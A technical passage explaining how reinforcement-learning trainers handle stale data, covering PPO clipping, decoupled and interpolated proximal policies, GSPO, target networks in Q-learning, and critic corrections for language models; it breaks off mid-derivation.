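$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

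In this formula, $\epsilon$ sets the clip range and is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearest limit. For a language model, the action $a_t$ is a token and the situation $s_t$ is the text before it. On the first step after fresh sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. It can take effect when the trainer takes further steps on the same batch, which Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to allow.

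"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares several limits on seven simulated robot tasks. Having some limit mattered far more than which one was used. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A clip range of 0.2 scored 0.82, and ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 scored 0.76 and 0.70. The best penalty on KL divergence scored 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy much worse than it had been at the start.

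### The four cases

A token's ratio can be too high or too low, and its advantage can be positive or negative. The table shows the four combinations with a clip range of 0.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises it, with a weight of 0.5 |
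| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers it, with a weight of 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the policy has already moved by more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so its gradient is zero. In the middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, so the minimum is the unclipped term and its gradient can still reverse the move.

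The weight in the third row has no ceiling. If the current policy makes a bad token ten times as likely as the old policy did, the term is −10 and the gradient carries a weight of 10. A ceiling would remove the gradient just when the policy most needs correcting, but without one, a single such token can dominate a batch. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, count this among the causes of instability in GRPO, where weights can't exceed $1+\epsilon$ for good answers but can reach any size for bad ones. When data is stale, a large ratio may come from changes accumulated over many updates rather than a mistake in the last one.

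Clipping stops a sample from pushing the policy further, but it does not correct for the sample having come from a different policy. In the earlier example, the old policy picked answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current policy picks each half the time. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, the old policy's average reward is 0.2, so B has an advantage of +0.8 and A has −0.2. B's ratio of 2.5 is above the clipping range and A's ratio of 0.625 is below it, so each has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. PPO therefore clips all ten old answers and the gradient is zero, even though the current policy still picks A half the time. The true gradient is 0.25 for a model whose only adjustable weight is the log-odds of B.

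The clip also does not firmly limit how far the policy moves. It checks only the tokens in the batch, and a clipped token's probability can keep changing because updates for other tokens change the same weights. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that in asynchronous training, PPO's clip blocks outward updates on sampled tokens but does not constrain the whole policy, so it only weakly controls very stale updates.

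### Separating the two jobs of the old policy

In the A/B example, learning stopped because the clip range was centred on a policy that the model had moved far away from. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) traced the problem to the old policy's two roles in PPO. It is the behaviour policy, which the importance ratio uses to correct for the data's origin, and it is also the centre of the trust region. In synchronous training, one version can fill both roles. With lag, the version that generated the data is a poor centre, because the only out-of-range tokens that still have a gradient are those that pull the model back towards it.

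Hilton and colleagues give the second job to a separate *proximal policy*, a recent version of the model that need not have written any data. Their objective, known as decoupled PPO, is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

where each $\pi$ stands for a policy's probability of token $t$. When the clip is inactive, the two fractions multiply to $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, the full importance ratio for the token. In the A/B example, let the proximal policy be the version just before the update, which picks each answer half the time. Then $u_t$ starts at 1 for every answer, so nothing is outside the range. The first fraction gives B a weight of 2.5 and A a weight of 0.625, and the gradient comes to the correct 0.25. Clipping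 begins only when the update has raised B's probability above 60%.

Hilton and colleagues tested decoupled PPO on 16 video games by holding each batch in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. Standard PPO uses a single old policy both to compute importance ratios and as the centre for clipping. When this was the most recent policy, the ratios were wrong and training became very unstable after even a small delay. When it was the behaviour policy, which had collected the data, small delays slowed learning unnecessarily. Decoupled PPO, which computes ratios with the behaviour policy but clips around a recent one, lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. On very stale data, though, clipping around the behaviour policy was more stable.

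Hilton and colleagues conclude that the distance from the behaviour policy doesn't matter in itself, and that a trainer only needs to limit how fast the policy changes. This contradicts the reasoning behind TRPO, whose error limit depends on the distance from the policy that produced the data. They acknowledge that the TRPO experiments favoured staying close to that policy, but suggest this was because such limits were easier to tune at the time. Their own result on very stale data is a reason for caution. Decoupling corrects the centre of the clip range but not the bias of token-level weights. The fraction outside the minimum has no cap, so it can grow large with lag. Hilton and colleagues kept the full ratio below 100 in these tests to avoid numerical problems.

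They proposed using a moving average of the model's recent weights as the proximal policy. This average approximates the model from a fixed number of steps ago without storing every version in between. With their settings, it increased PPO's computation by about 30%.

### AReaL's test of lag

In *AREAL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) brought decoupled PPO to asynchronous training of language models. They considered a moving average too resource-intensive for large models, so their proximal policy is the version of the model just before each training step. When a batch arrives, the trainer runs all the text in it through that version once to get the token probabilities.

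To see how much the change helps, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 250 steps, using either standard PPO or the decoupled objective, with different upper limits on lag. They counted lag in training steps, each of which includes several gradient updates. Before training, the model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The table gives its scores after training.

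| Maximum lag | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| Unlimited | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With the decoupled objective, a lag of up to eight steps lowered scores by at most one percentage point. With standard PPO, scores fell by two points at a lag of two and by at least six points at lags of four or more. The standard run at a lag of four ended below its starting point and was the worst run on the three other mathematics tests in the comparison. The score was higher at a lag of eight, so lag alone can't explain the drop at four. Fu and colleagues report one score per setting, and the run at four may have gone wrong.

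Even with the decoupled objective, a run with no limit on lag finished five points below synchronous training. Most of the speedup came from the first few steps of lag. Throughput rose from about 129,000 tokens a second with no lag to 269,000 at a lag of one and 357,000 at two, but removing the limit raised it only to 397,000. In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues used the decoupled objective with a maximum lag of eight and trained the same size of model in 14.8 hours. A synchronous version of their system took 41.0 hours and reached nearly the same score.

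### A cheaper proximal policy

The extra pass through the model takes several seconds per training step. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid it by estimating the proximal policy's probabilities from two numbers that the trainer already has for each token:

$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}}=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{behav}}+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \alpha=\frac1d$$

where $d$ is the token's lag, and $\alpha$ is 1 when there is no lag. The older the data, the closer the estimate is to the current policy. Suppose a token's probability has doubled over a lag of four. Standard PPO would compare a ratio of 2 with its upper limit of 1.2. A-3PO compares $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, and lets the update through.

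The estimate cut the time for this calculation from 4 to 8 seconds a step to about a millisecond. The effect on total training time was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model took 14.5 hours to train with A-3PO, 16.1 with ordinary decoupled PPO, which recomputes the proximal policy, and 26.2 with synchronous GRPO. The 1.8-fold speedup that Li and colleagues report is relative to synchronous training. Compared with decoupled PPO, A-3PO was 1.1 times as fast on this model and 1.2 times as fast on a smaller one, with rewards within 0.01 in both cases. On the larger model, synchronous training also earned a much lower final reward (0.443, against 0.623 for A-3PO). Better handling of stale data can't explain that gap, because synchronous training has no lag to correct.

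A-3PO's estimate does not match any version of the model that existed. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, prove that interpolating a proximal policy in this way only moves the limits on the single ratio between the current policy and the behaviour policy. For a good token, A-3PO's upper limit becomes $1.2^d$, where $d$ is the lag. This is the usual 1.2 at a lag of one, about 2.1 at four and 4.3 at eight. A-3PO is thus equivalent to a clip range that widens with lag. Li and colleagues cite its smaller number of clipped tokens as a sign of stability, but wider limits alone would reduce clipping.

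### Missing old logits

The ratio between the current policy and the behaviour policy mixes the effects of lag and engine mismatch. Many systems handle the two separately by splitting the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generation program recorded for a token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training program would give it with the same old weights. Guan and colleagues argue that the two factors need different limits. Mismatch is a numerical error that can go in either direction, so its filter should be strict and symmetrical around 1. The limit on policy change should be looser and depend on the sign of the advantage, as PPO's clip does. A single limit for both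 is either so strict that it slows learning or so loose that it lets in noisy tokens.

The split requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which asynchronous systems often can't provide. By the time a slow rollout reaches the trainer, the trainer has usually replaced the weights that generated it. If the generators switched weights partway through the rollout, the split requires probabilities from several versions that are no longer available. Guan and colleagues call these missing values *old logits*, after the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

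Systems commonly substitute a later version of the model for the one that generated the data. The two factors still multiply to the right total, but some of the lag is now counted as mismatch. Suppose the generator recorded a probability of 0.200 for a token, the training program would have given 0.210 with the same weights, and the current policy gives 0.252. The correct split is 1.05 for mismatch and 1.20 for lag. If the trainer substitutes a later version that gives 0.240, the split becomes 1.20 for mismatch and 1.05 for lag. A filter for numerical errors may then discard the token because the model has learned, while the clip is applied to a ratio that reflects only a 5% change.

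Guan and colleagues describe three ways to get the exact old probabilities. A system can keep a snapshot of every recent version of the model and reload the right one. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this took 76 GB of memory and an extra 150 seconds. A system can also run a second copy of the model only to compute old probabilities. In their test, this made the training stage 7% faster or 7% slower, depending on how they divided the hardware. Finally, a system can pause generation before every weight update and compute the probabilities of all unfinished rollouts while the old weights are still loaded, but this causes repeated stalls.

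They also revised the moving average that Hilton and colleagues proposed. Its decay rate keeps its centre near the middle of the range of versions in use, and it resets to the current weights when filtering and clipping leave fewer than 90% of tokens active. Without the reset, the average fell so far behind in one experiment that the filter rejected most of the data. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the moving average took 15 GB of memory and 34 seconds. The table gives that model's average success rates on simulated customer-service and delivery tasks after training with a lag of at most three versions.

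| Stand-in for the old policy | Retail | Airline | Telecom | In-store | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later available version | 65.4% | 57.0% | 44.8% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| Linear interpolation | 65.8% | 53.5% | 44.0% | 31.5% | 20.7% |
| Revised moving average | 67.8% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 33.4% | 28.5% |
| None (exact values from snapshots) | 69.7% | 59.0% | 45.0% | 34.6% | 30.7% |

The moving average beat both of the other approximations on every task and came close to the exact values. Some gaps were only a point or two, and on telecom the choice made almost no difference. This test interpolated ordinary probabilities, whereas A-3PO interpolates their logarithms, but the proof about shifted limits covers both. Guan and colleagues warn that the moving average may become unreliable when version gaps are extreme.

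### Clipping whole answers with GSPO

All of these methods clip tokens one at a time. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, argue that this is the wrong unit. Their algorithm, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), computes one ratio for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratios of the answer's $T$ tokens. GSPO replaces $r_t$ with $s$ in PPO's formula, so it either keeps or clips the entire answer, and every token in the answer gets the same weight. A fixed limit on the full product would be stricter for longer answers, and taking the root avoids this.

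Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for correcting at the level of the whole answer instead of the token. First, the reward is given for the whole answer, so the correction should apply to the whole answer too. Second, importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but a token-level weight rests on one sampled token at each position. They conclude that such weights add noise, which builds up over long answers until training collapses. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because a single sample's importance ratio is correct on average whether it covers a token or an answer, and the averaging takes place over the batch. GSPO's ratio is also computed from a single sample, and the root GSPO takes means it isn't a true importance ratio.

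GSPO works better as a filter than as a correction. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set its limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. If one token in a correct 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest are exactly 1, GRPO would drop only that token. GSPO would drop the whole answer, because the geometric mean of the ratios is about 1.00041, just above its upper limit. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in the experiments, yet the model learned more from the same amount of computing.

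*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. Its experiments compared GSPO with a version that kept the clip but removed the weights, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and mathematics problems. The learning curves mostly overlapped. When the limits are as narrow as those Zheng and colleagues used, most answers that aren't clipped have weights close to 1 anyway.

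GSPO limits the average change per token, measured as a geometric mean, so the same limits allow the probability of a whole answer to change more when the answer is longer. A geometric mean of 1.0004 allows the probability of a 1,000-token answer to rise by about 49%, but that of a 10,000-token answer to rise 55-fold.

GSPO's clearest practical advantage is with mixture-of-experts models. In a 48-layer mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that processed the same text. Token ratios then fluctuated, and GRPO needed a special procedure to train properly. GSPO trained stably without it because the probability of the whole answer changed much less. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that GSPO could use the generation program's recorded probabilities directly, which would avoid the problem of missing old logits, but this looks difficult with their clip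 range. At the mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token that other researchers measured, a typical 10,000-token answer would start with a ratio of about 0.9992. The lower limit is 0.9997, so GSPO would clip most wrong answers before the model had changed.

Developers still disagree about whether to set weights for each token or for the whole answer. Later in 2025, Zheng, Dang and other members of the same Qwen team returned to token-level weights as the basis for stable training. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every stage of training an agent on a series of tasks, on the grounds that token-level weights become too noisy over long episodes. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO can't distinguish the parts of a long chain of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant of GSPO that gives each token its own advantage, but it still takes its ratio from the whole answer, so one unusual passage can exclude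 the rest from the update.

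## Learning values from old data with lagged target networks

A trainer can reuse old data without importance weights if it learns the values of actions instead of following a policy gradient. The immediate result of an action does not depend on which policy chose it, so *Q-learning*, the standard method, can learn from data collected by any policy. But Q-learning trains value estimates on other value estimates, and with a neural network and off-policy data, this can make the estimates grow without limit. Developers therefore compute the training targets with a *target network*, a delayed copy of the value network, which slows this feedback and sometimes stops it. In language-model training, a value network trained on stale answers has a different problem, because it learns how well the old policy would have finished them rather than the current one.

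### Q-learning, replay and target networks

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. Each training example is a single step, made up of the situation, the action, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The update moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

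Suppose a player in a maze moves right, earns nothing and reaches a junction where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the target for moving right is 9. If the old estimate was 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises it to 5.4. The update is the same even if the player then turned the wrong way and lost, because the target assumes the best action at the junction. A policy gradient update would have been based on the lost game, and would have needed importance ratios to correct for the wrong turn.

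Q-learning finds the best policy if the trainer keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation and the data keeps covering all of these combinations. Games have far too many situations to keep separate estimates. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari games from the screen image, used a neural network to make the estimates and added two techniques to keep learning stable.

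DQN stores its latest million steps in a *replay buffer* and draws random training batches from it. Random draws break up the long runs of nearly identical frames in a game, and they let DQN use each step about eight times. DQN makes one update for every four steps of play, so the oldest data in the buffer is 250,000 updates old, as Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*.

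The other device is the target network. DQN computes $y$ with an old copy of its weights, $\bar\theta$, and replaces the copy with the live weights $\theta$ after a fixed number of updates. Many later algorithms use a slow average instead:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\bar\theta+\tau\,\theta$$

With $\tau=0.005$, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 200 updates. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces this version to DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for both versions, which is that if one network produces both predictions and targets, each update changes them together, and they can grow without bound.

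### Why the estimates can diverge

Divergence requires the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data, and function approximation (where different situations share weights), which researchers call the *deadly triad*. A small example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) combines all three. A value function with a single weight, $w$, assigns a value of $w$ to one situation and $2w$ to the next. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. The data contains only the step from the first situation to the second.

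With learning rate $\alpha$ and a discount of 0.9, each update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(0+0.9\times2w-w)=(1+0.8\alpha)\,w$$

The update raises $w$ to bring the first value closer to its target, but this raises the target by 1.8 times as much. Unless $w$ starts at zero, it grows without limit.

If we instead freeze the target at $1.8\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the copied weight, the live weight settles at $1.8\bar w$. The next copy multiplies the target by 1.8, and the live weight converges to the new value. The table shows both cases for a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

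| Updates | $w$ with a live target | $w$ with a copy every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,200 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 4.8 million | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | $2.7\times10^{33}$ | 357 |

The target network slows the divergence enormously but doesn't cure it. A slow average doesn't either, however small $\tau$ is.

Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the divergence. If each situation had its own entry in a table, training the first value would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual total reward, which is zero. On-policy data would contain several steps from the second situation for each one from the first, and training on those from the second would pull $w$ back down. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective, so nothing guarantees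 that an update brings the estimates closer to a solution.

### When a target network is a cure

The two-state example diverges because each complete refit multiplies the weight by 1.8, no matter how slowly the trainer carries it out. A target network can help when each complete refit would shrink the error but the mix of data makes live updates unstable.

For example, let $u$ and $v$ be the values of two situations. The first leads to a situation with a discounted value of $1.5u-2v$, and the second to one worth $u-v$ after discounting. Rewards are again zero, and the buffer holds no steps from the later situations. If it holds ten steps from the first situation for every one from the second, live updates make both weights spiral outwards, because $v$ adjusts too slowly to stop $u$ from growing. A complete refit against a frozen copy sets $u$ to $1.5u-2v$ and $v$ to $u-v$, whatever the mix.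 Each refit shrinks the weights by about 29% on average, so repeated refits converge to the correct answer of zero. The copy has to stay frozen long enough for $v$ to get close to its target.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* proves a convergence result for Q-learning with values that are linear in the weights, as in both examples. If certain spectral conditions hold, a long enough copy period or a small enough $\tau$ makes the weights converge exactly to a solution of the projected Bellman equation, even with a constant learning rate. At that solution, the estimates match their own targets as closely as a linear function can. The spectral conditions limit the eigenvalues of the matrices that describe the updates. Those eigenvalues determine whether repeated updates shrink or magnify an error. The $w$ and $2w$ example can't meet these conditions at a discount of 0.9.

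According to the same paper, one earlier proof allows nonlinear value functions, such as neural networks, but assumes they are regular and well conditioned. Another covers linear functions with more weights than they need, and mainly applies to estimating values rather than finding the best policy. None of these results guarantees that DQN itself converges.

### How often it happens in practice

DeepMind's original evidence for the two devices, published in 2015, came from training agents on five Atari games with and without each device. On Breakout, the full agent scored 317 points. It scored 241 without the target network, 10 without replay, and 3 without either. The target network mattered more on Seaquest, where removing it cut the score from 2,894 to 823 and removing replay cut it to 1,003. The researchers recorded each agent's best score during training, so an agent whose performance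 peaked and then collapsed could still receive a high score.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later measured the instability directly. They trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate above that *soft divergence*.

No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common, affecting 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. Part of the cause was overestimation, because taking the maximum over several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Double Q-learning reduces this by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. Soft divergence occurred in roughly 10% of runs with standard double Q-learning, which takes its values from the target network, and in 33% of runs with a version that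 does not. Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels. The two-weight version of the $w$ and $2w$ example behaves the same way, which may be why real networks fare better than the textbook case.

The amount of bootstrapping mattered even more. An *n-step return* adds up $n$ actual rewards before it uses an estimate, so errors in the estimate count for less. Ordinary Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94% of runs with one-step returns and 21% with ten-step returns. Making the data more off-policy, by replaying surprising steps more often, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Runs with unrealistic values usually played worse too. But van Hasselt and colleagues report that the variant with the best median score used ordinary Q-learning, with no target network in its value targets, along with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling. These runs lasted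 only about 20 million frames, so the same variant might not score best after full-length training.

### The age of data in the buffer

A larger buffer holds more varied data, but the data is normally older too. Fedus and colleagues separated the two effects by changing how many steps the agent played between updates. They used Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, on 14 Atari games and kept the number of updates fixed. The table gives the median change in score relative to the standard settings.

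| Age of oldest data, in updates | Buffer of 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | −32% | +17% | – |
| 250,000 | −70% | 0% (standard) | +18% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −57% | +29% |
| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −55% |

Fresher data usually helped, even though Q-learning can in theory learn from data of any age. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because agents with fresher data also saw far more of the game. With a million-step buffer, keeping all data under 25,000 updates old takes ten times as much play per update as the standard setting.

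Older data gave better scores in one part of the table. With the largest buffer, scores were lower when the oldest data was 250,000 updates old than when it was 2.5 million updates old. Two games with rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, caused the drop. Agents that trained only on recent play did not seem to find the rewards at all.

The benefit of a larger buffer also depended on *n*-step returns. Ten times the capacity improved Rainbow's score by 29% when the ratio of updates to play stayed the same, but did not help DQN, which used one-step returns. DQN did benefit when it was given *n*-step returns, and Rainbow no longer benefited without them. This is odd in theory because the rewards in an *n*-step return come from actions that an older policy chose, and neither agent corrects for that. Fedus and colleagues found that *n*-step returns helped even agents trained only on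 another agent's recorded play. Their best explanation is that a large buffer smooths out the extra noise in *n*-step returns, but their tests only partly supported it.

Replay is also starting to be used in language-model training, where age is again a rough guide to whether stored data is still usable. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) stores groups of answers for GRPO and accepts an old group only if the current policy has not drifted too far from it. Older groups failed this test more often, but some of the youngest failed too, and the ages of accepted and rejected groups overlapped considerably.

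### Doing without target networks

A target network delays the use of new information. If the live network has just learned that a position is lost, positions that lead to it keep their old targets until the next copy. To avoid this delay, researchers have looked for other ways to keep the estimates stable. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) examined when an approximation to the update shrinks the largest error. They used the answer to design an algorithm without target networks, which performed near or above the best methods of the time on simulated robot tasks.

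Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced PQN (parallelised Q-network), an algorithm that plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the steps as they arrive, so it doesn't need DQN's large replay buffer. It replaces DQN's target network with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread.

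The $w$ and $2w$ example suggests why this helps. The weight grew because the second situation's signal was twice as strong as the first's. If both signals were 1, the update would be $\alpha(0.9w-w)=-0.1\alpha w$, and $w$ would shrink to zero. With a single weight, equal signals would also make the two situations indistinguishable. A real network has many signals, so it can equalise their overall strength across situations and still distinguish the situations by the pattern of signals.

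Gallici and colleagues prove that such updates converge with off-policy data and no target network, for a value network with one normalised hidden layer. The layer must be wide enough, and training must penalise large weights. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within bounds and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace. At convergence, the estimates agree with their own targets on average, but they may still be wrong. In their experiments, the penalty was necessary only for Baird's counterexample, a problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge.

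On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher after one hour of training than PPO did after 2.5 hours. Across all 57 games, it needed 100 million more frames than Rainbow to match its median score, but trained about 50 times as fast. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN reached 16% of the maximum score, compared with 15.3% for PPO. Its weakest results were on games that need a lot of exploration.

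These results are weaker evidence about old data than the theorem is, because PQN learns from fresh data generated by the current network, apart from occasional random moves. In one test, a version of PQN that used old data from a million-step buffer reached the same final score but took six times as long, because reading the buffer was slow. So without a target network, old data did this algorithm no visible harm but also brought no benefit.

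Newer work differs on whether to keep the target network. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and changes the part of the network that processes the image, still with no target network or replay buffer. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* keeps the target network and tries to offset its staleness.

### Stale advantages in language models

GRPO has no value network, but PPO trains one, called a *critic*, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Each token's advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. In the simplest version, the critic's target is the final reward, with no bootstrapping, so the runaway feedback of Q-learning can't occur.

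The origin of the data still matters, because an older version of the model wrote the rest of the answer. Suppose a mathematics problem can be solved by two methods. Both versions of the model succeed with the first half the time. The old version succeeded with the second 30% of the time, but the current one succeeds 80% of the time. Stale answers give the second method a negative advantage, although it is now the better choice. Importance ratios on the tokens that choose the method would not correct the sign of that advantage, because the old version's mistakes are in later tokens.

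*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) shows that a critic trained this way learns the old policy's values. The gap between the two policies' values was largest near the start of an answer, where the most text remains. The paper also explains why V-trace, the standard correction for games, transfers badly. The reward arrives only at the last token, so a short correction window never reaches it directly, while a long one multiplies thousands of coefficients that are at most 1. If their typical size is 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away keeps about 0.005% of its weight. BRACE multiplies the coefficients of at most 100 tokens, then passes the actual reward back without further weighting.

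COPC (coupled off-policy correction) avoids the product entirely. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call the problem *advantage staleness* and correct the ratios and the advantages separately. For the ratios, COPC drops any token whose importance ratio lies outside the range 0.80 to 1.28 and weights the others by their ratio. For the advantages, it starts from the critic's prediction error at each token, $\delta_j=r_j+V_{j+1}-V_j$, where $V_j$ is the predicted reward before token $j$. It then weights each later error by that token's own ratio, clipped to the same range:

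$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j,\qquad \bar\rho_j=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_j)}{\mu(y_j)},\,0.80,\,1.28\right)$$

If every ratio is 1, the errors add up to the final reward minus the prediction, which is PPO's ordinary advantage. Otherwise, errors at tokens that are more likely under the current policy get more weight. The final reward's coefficient stays between 0.80 and 1.28 however long the answer is.

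The critic trains on a similar sum, $V_t+\sum_{j\ge t}\bar\rho_j\delta_j$. Hu and colleagues prove that its exact solution is the value of a policy proportional to $\mu\bar\rho$. In the earlier A/B example, that policy picks A 71% of the time, compared with 80% for the old policy and 50% for the current one, so the correction covers less than a third of the gap. The correction is complete when all ratios lie within the range.

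The corrected target reintroduces bootstrapping because it contains value estimates. COPC computes the target from the critic's predictions just before the update, which works like a target network with a very short delay. It also limits how far each prediction can move, and its narrow range of weights keeps the share of bootstrapping small. The convergence proof assumes exact updates on a finite number of situations, so it doesn't rule out divergence with a neural network. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if each token has its own weight, the value estimates between tokens no longer cancel out, and the leftover noise grows with the length of the answer. BRACE leaves distant errors unweighted for this reason.

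Hu and colleagues also argue that developers should tune the two corrections together, because an error in the ratio multiplies an error in the advantage. In tests at lags of 8, 12 and 16, loosening the advantage correction improved accuracy when the ratio filter was strict and reduced it when the filter was loose. They used a middle setting for both in all their main experiments. The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with access to Python on five mathematics tests, and of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a search tool on seven question-answering tests.

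| Method | Mathematics (lag up to 8) | Search (lag up to 14) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-trace | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| AReaL's decoupled PPO | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

Without the advantage correction, COPC did slightly worse than AReaL's method, so the correction accounts for its lead. On search, most of the other methods collapsed late in training, but COPC did not. It took about 1% longer per step than asynchronous PPO and was 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. The accuracy comparison does not include a synchronous run, so it can't show how much COPC reduced the damage from lag.

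Hu and colleagues then raised the lag limit on the mathematics task in steps from 8 to 64. Training remained stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended about the same at every setting. They tested no other method at 64, so the result doesn't show that the advantage correction was responsible. VCPO had already kept a larger model stable at a lag of 128 without a critic. In a test similar to Hu and colleagues', BRACE was more sensitive to the lag limit than their method. Its score fell from 0.39 at a limit of 5 to 0.35 at 10 and about 0.30 at 15, then hardly changed up to 50. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show which correction handles lag better.

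## Objectives that do not require fresh data

Importance weighting and clipping both start from a formula that assumes fresh data and adjust it for old data. Some researchers instead choose an objective that stays valid on old data. The main approach uses regression to fit the model to an equation that the ideal policy satisfies for every possible output, whatever its source. Two other methods keep some weights but choose them so that old data does not destabilise training. However, with regression the model learns only about outputs in the data, and all of these methods still need new data from time to time.

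In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) object that importance weights add noise. They add that making the generation program match the training program slows generation and does not address lag. They also point out that off-policy algorithms often learn more efficiently than PPO in robotics and video games.

### An equation that holds for every output

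Suppose a trainer wants a high average reward but also wants the policy $\pi$ to stay close to a fixed *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

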